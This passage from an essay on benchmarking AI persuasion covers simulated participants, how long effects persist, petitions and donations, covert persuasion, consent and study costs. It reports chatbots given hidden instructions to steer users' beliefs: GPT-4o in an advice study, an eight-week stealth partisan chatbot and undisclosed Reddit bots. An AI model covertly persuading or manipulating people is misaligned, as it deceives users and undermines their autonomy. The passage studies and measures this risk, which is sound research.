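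Suppose real conservatives move 6 points after an argument about loyalty and 6 points after one about fairness, while simulated conservatives move 10 and 2. The simulation then shows an 8-point advantage for loyalty that doesn't exist. A developer might conclude that a model becomes dangerous when it knows people's politics. If the developer also used the simulation to train a model to persuade, the training would reward appeals to loyalty over appeals to fairness, even though both work equally well on real conservatives.

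Researchers can check the simulation by running it on experiments in which people showed no matching effect, such as Kim and colleagues' test of loyalty, authority and purity messages. If simulated conservatives respond to those messages, the benchmark shouldn't use the simulation to measure matching. A new, unpublished human experiment would be a better test, because the model's training data may include the published results.

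Researchers can also describe each persona with a real person's answers to a moral foundations questionnaire and omit the word "conservative". Reinero and colleagues found that care was the top value for most conservatives, so many of these personas should differ from the stereotype. If the matching effect then largely disappears, the label was probably causing it.

### Trying to persuade and succeeding

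Automated tests are more reliable for measuring whether a model attempts persuasion than whether the attempt changes a person's views, because the evidence of an attempt is in the text. Another model can read the transcripts and record whether the persuader argued for its assigned side or used a manipulative tactic.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, compared the two directly. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer the person towards a particular belief. The researchers then scored every transcript with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion.

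Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved. That correlation was 0.137, so the rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief change. The methods may still be useful for finding manipulative language, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many people a model would persuade.

Asking models to predict the belief change itself worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the best model's typical error was still 20 points on a 100-point scale. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so its predictions were only slightly better than guessing the average change for everyone. The model could also read what the real person had written, which wouldn't exist in a fully simulated test.

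### Screening between human rounds

A benchmark can still use simulated participants to decide which models to test on people next. Suppose it tests models on people every six months. Between those rounds, each new model argues with the same simulated participants as the models from the last round. If the new model scores close to or above the most persuasive of those models, the developer tests it on people ahead of schedule.

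The threshold should be low, because a missed experiment could leave a very persuasive model in use for months, which is worse than wasting money on an unnecessary one. A low simulated score shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe. The human rounds should also include some low-scoring models chosen at random, to measure how often the screening misses a persuasive one, and the program that only repeats the claim, to check whether people resist it as expected.

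The model that plays the participants has to stay the same between rounds, and replacing it with a newer one may not help. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that a study based on data from about 208,000 people found that assistant training makes models worse at imitating people, and that the problem grows with each model generation. Any replacement therefore has to be checked against human results again. Using several models as participants is a limited safeguard, because the models in the Reddit study agreed with one another much more than with people.

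Simulations can also make the human rounds slightly cheaper. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when adding model predictions to human data makes estimates more precise. One way to combine them is

estimate = H + w × (S₁ − S₂)

H is the effect measured in people, S₂ is the simulated effect for those same people, and S₁ is the simulated effect in a much larger sample from the same population. The weight w depends on how well the simulations predict people's answers. Any consistent exaggeration affects S₁ and S₂ equally and cancels out, so the estimate is valid even if the simulations are poor.

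However, the method only modestly reduces the number of people needed. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of r after adjusting for people's first ratings, the reduction is at most a fraction r². With a correlation of 0.4, comparing two models would require about 2,640 people at best, instead of 3,140.

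## Persistence, behaviour and real-world exposure

Most persuasion scores measure people's opinions a few minutes after a conversation with a chatbot that researchers paid them to have. A campaign manager or a regulator wants to know what people will think weeks later, how they will act, and how many would have talked to the chatbot without being paid.

### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the first of the UK experiments on persuasion strategies. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. At that rate, an initial effect of 10 points would shrink to about 4 points after a month.

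The contests with human experts had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated their policies again. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI systems' lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

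The AI systems kept 14% of their effect and the humans 5%, but the human estimate is too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer. The interval for the humans' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they may have kept a quarter of their original effect or none of it.

The two follow-ups involved different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. A steady loss of 60% a month would leave practically nothing after ten months. Some of what disappears may never have been persuasion, since a participant who exaggerated their agreement to please the researcher has little reason to do so again months later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the part that lasts is harder to explain this way.

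Crabtree and colleagues followed up with participants only a week after the conversations about transgender rights. The table shows their estimates, adjusted for participants' initial feelings and for dropout.

| Outcome | Immediate effect | Effect a week later | Interval a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with equal rights (standard deviations) | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Intention to act (standard deviations) | 0.23 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.17 |
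| Warmth (points out of 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 | −0.7 to 4.7 |

None of the effects was statistically significant after a week, but only the intention to act had clearly faded. The estimate for equal rights had not changed. It lost significance because fewer than half of the participants came back, which widened the interval.

Follow-ups can also measure how firmly people hold their opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The AI did not increase their confidence even when instructed to strengthen their views. A person who gives the same rating as before but feels less sure of it may be easier to persuade later.

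### Who comes back

Among people who finished Crabtree and colleagues' first survey, 56% of the control group and 58% of the conversation group did not return. Although these rates are similar, the two groups may have lost different kinds of people.

Suppose half of the participants in each group support a policy and rate it 70, and the other half oppose it and rate it 30. A conversation moves everyone's rating by 6 points, but the effect disappears within a month. In the control group, half of the supporters and half of the opponents return for the follow-up, so the average is 50. In the conversation group, 60% of supporters return but only 40% of opponents, because some opponents remember being lectured and ignore the invitation. The average among those who return is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54. The follow-up so appears to show a lasting effect of 4 points, even though the effect has disappeared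 and half of each group returned.

Uneven dropout may have inflated the follow-up result in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment. The unadjusted effect on agreement with equal rights rose from 0.13 standard deviations to 0.19 over the week, although nobody had talked to the chatbot again. Adjusting for how warmly people had felt towards transgender people at the start reduced the later figure to 0.12. This suggests that the people who returned from the conversation group had initially been more sympathetic than those who returned from the control group.

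Adjusting for initial opinions would remove all the bias in the invented example, but it can't correct for people who return because the conversation had a lasting effect on them. If people who still agree with the chatbot are keener to take part again, the follow-up will overstate persistence even if everyone started with the same opinion.

Researchers should also calculate the immediate effect among only the participants who returned for the follow-up. If they divide the follow-up effect by the immediate effect in the full sample, the ratio reflects both fading and a change in who answered. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem in the contests by calculating both effects from the same conversations. Return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and the AI systems' lead remained when the researchers reweighted the sample and calculated bounds for dropout.

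### From opinions to actions

In the older framing experiments, the average effect on behaviour was about a quarter of the effect on attitudes, and none of the ten climate messages in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy increased donations. But Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, about three times the 7 pence increase achieved by professional canvassers.

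The contrast is partly due to different comparison groups, because "three times as much" compares Claude with human canvassers. That ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude's lead over them of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is more reliable. Claude's effect relative to a placebo conversation is the fair comparison with the climate messages' null result, and at 21 pence it is still large.

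The format differed too. A typical fundraising conversation lasted ten minutes and five turns, so Claude could answer people's doubts about the charity. But Goldwert and colleagues' purity appeal increased donations without a conversation, using a text and a short writing task.

The size of the request also matters. Participants in the fundraising experiment could give any part of a bonus they had just earned. An argument that persuades someone to donate 21 pence of a bonus may not persuade them to set up a monthly payment.

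I suspect the purpose of the conversation mattered most. Claude was asking for a donation and had been instructed to explain what each donation would achieve. A message about the scientific consensus on climate change supports a belief, but the reader has to work out that donating would be a sensible response.

Another experiment fits this explanation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to a model about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or about something non-political. The models' task was to get people to sign. In the first of two studies, the models increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by only 8 pence, or about 5% of the bonus. The causes and models differed from those in the fundraising experiment,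 so the comparison is rough.

The models were much better at getting signatures. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

#### Different arguments for different outcomes

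The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

With so few data points, these correlations are very uncertain. The interval is about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship is possible. The comparison of strategies is better evidence. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions, but they increased signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A combination of all the strategies increased it by 23.7, and asking people to plan when and how they would act also did well, at 21.2.

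Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already supported it. A benchmark that recruits opponents because their opinions have the most room to change would largely miss a model's ability to mobilise supporters.

Persistence also matters less when the goal is a single action. In the fundraising experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but the charity kept the money from the first decision. Similarly, a petition signature still counts if the signatory later loses interest.

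### Eight weeks with a quietly partisan chatbot

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation and then found themselves in an argument about a cause. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the argument has to wait for an opportunity. In this pre-registered field experiment, software randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

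- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade
- the same kind of chatbot without these instructions
- the unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

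The covert effect is small and may be zero. If the three groups were the same size and ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. Even the top of that range is a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

#### Rare exposure or weak arguments?

The covert chatbot may have failed because the policy hardly ever came up, or because its arguments had little effect when it did. We can't tell which from the average effect, because it equals the share of people who raised the topic multiplied by the average effect on those people. The table shows how large the effect on those people would have to be, for different shares, to produce an overall average of 0.034.

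| Share who ever raised the topic | Average effect on those people (standard deviations) | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |

The covert arguments worked almost as well as the open conversation if only a tenth of participants mentioned the policy, but they hardly worked at all if everybody did.

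Researchers can use the chatbots' logs to determine which row applies. The covert chatbot waited for people to raise the topic, so its instructions can't have influenced who raised it the first time. Researchers can therefore compare the attitudes of people who raised it in the covert and unmodified groups, much as canvassing researchers do with placebo visits. The number of times each person raised the topic also matters, because one passing remark in eight weeks gives the chatbot much less opportunity to persuade than a weekly discussion.

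Two other differences would make the covert arguments look weaker. The open conversation came at the end, while the covert arguments were spread over eight weeks and had time to fade. If they were spread evenly and lost 60% of their effect every month, a little under half of their effect would remain on average. Fading could therefore explain about a twofold difference between the two effects, but the actual difference is tenfold.

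The other difference is that covert persuasion has to be restrained. Someone asking for help with a wage spreadsheet may accept a remark about the minimum wage, but would notice a ten-minute argument against it. People who raise an economic policy unprompted may also have the firmest views. So even the effect per exposure wouldn't show how well the same arguments would work on someone who had sat down to discuss the policy.

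### Does a survey score overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. The first campaigns to use chatbots have struggled to get people to talk. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a growing number of campaigns in the American midterm elections used language models to text voters. The software can hold thousands of conversations a day, but Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. If a conversation moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average change among all the targeted voters would be 0.17 points.

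Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This evidence is much weaker because it concerns advertisements rather than conversations, and because a four-point polling error could easily hide a small effect in the other direction.

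The best reply to Kalla is that exposure depends on who controls the chatbot. The covert chatbot in the experiment waited for one economic policy to come up. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could have it raise the subject, or slant its answers when people asked directly how to vote. Even a tiny average effect could matter if the chatbot had many users, since one percentage point of 20 million users is 200,000 people. Chatbots can also compete with traditional campaign methods despite the difficulty of reaching voters. Simon quotes an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods.

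The other way to read the survey results is as a measure of capability, or what a model can do once somebody is listening. Kalla's experiment supports this reading too, because a single open conversation had a large effect. In some commercial settings, people listen willingly without being paid by researchers. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a paper on training a sales chatbot, describes two field experiments in which chatbots affected real purchases. In one, a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales on a large retail platform by 16.3% compared with no such service. In the other, from 2019, chatbots selling loan renewals did as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones.

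Those experiments don't show that the same ability would work on voters. Shoppers who ask about a product already want to talk about it, and the retail result may reflect useful answers more than persuasion. In the loan experiment, telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by nearly 80%, so the result depended heavily on customers not knowing this.

A more serious objection to the capability reading is that persuading people includes getting and keeping their attention, which a test can't measure if it pays participants to read. A model that writes 300 words full of statistics may rank first in a paid survey but lose a voter's attention with its first text message. Another model might be less convincing over ten minutes but much better at getting a reply. The survey would then rank the models wrongly, which is worse than overstating all their effects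 by the same proportion.

Current evidence suggests that a survey score reasonably measures how well a model can persuade a willing listener, but poorly predicts the model's effect on an election. Predicting that effect would also require knowing how many people have such conversations, how long the persuasion lasts, and what the opposing side does in the meantime.

### Realism and consent

The most realistic experiment would test people who don't know they are in one. Without telling users, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post replies on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's moderators denounced the experiment as unauthorised, and the results circulated only as an extended abstract by unnamed researchers. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later analysed the persuasive tactics in the models' comments.

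The experiment was realistic because the users had not consented. They had chosen their own topics and were arguing in their spare time, and a notice about persuasive chatbots might have changed whom they answered and what they believed. A benchmark can't rely on experiments without consent, since few ethics boards would approve one for every new model and no platform is likely to welcome them.

Researchers can instead recruit people openly and hide only the chatbot's aim. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, the experiment on defence spending, took this approach with an ethics board's approval. Its researchers acknowledge that some risks remain: participants' attitudes may shift for a while, they may feel bad when they learn that the chatbot was biased, and hidden persuasion may come to seem normal. Telling participants the truth afterwards,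 as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the petition experiments, only partly addresses these risks.

Telling people in advance that a chatbot will try to persuade them would be simpler if it didn't change the result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by 9.1 points. But the interval is wide enough that the warning could have reduced the effect by up to about 6 points, roughly half of the effect without a warning, so the two results are compatible. The warnings also differed, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, which is a good reason to distrust it.

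### What a benchmark can afford

A follow-up survey after a month is fairly cheap, because participants only have to answer the main questions again. With a residual standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a remaining effect of 4 points takes about 390 people per group at the follow-up, or 780 per group at the start if half of them return. Comparing the persistence of two models' effects takes far more participants. A 2-point gap between the models would shrink to 0.8 points if 40% of it remained, and detecting that would take about 9,800 returning participants per model. A benchmark can therefore report roughly how much of a model's effect lasts, but it can't rank models by persistence.

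Measuring a real action at the end of the session adds little to its cost. The benchmark could give everyone a small bonus and the chance to donate some of it, or a link to a real petition. If about 30% of people sign, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points between two models takes around 1,320 people per model. The petition experiments suggest that getting people to act calls for different arguments than changing their attitudes, so the benchmark should test action in separate conversations, where the model is instructed to get people to act. Because a real signature or donation has consequences outside the experiment, researchers should avoid harmful causes and let participants withdraw once they know the chatbot's aim.

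Willingness to talk is also easy to measure. The benchmark could offer some participants the same payment whether they talk to the chatbot or skip it, then report how many start a conversation and how many are still there after five turns. Survey participants are more patient than voters who get an unexpected text, so the figures would be too high, but they could still identify a model that persuades well and yet bores people.

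A field experiment like Kalla's is too expensive to repeat for every model. Under the same assumptions as before, detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 4,900 people per group for eight weeks, and comparing two covert chatbots with each other would take far more. One such experiment every year or two, with a single capable model, would be enough to check whether everyday exposure still has little effect. In between, developers could publish how often their users bring up political subjects, which they can estimate from their logs without trying to persuade anyone.
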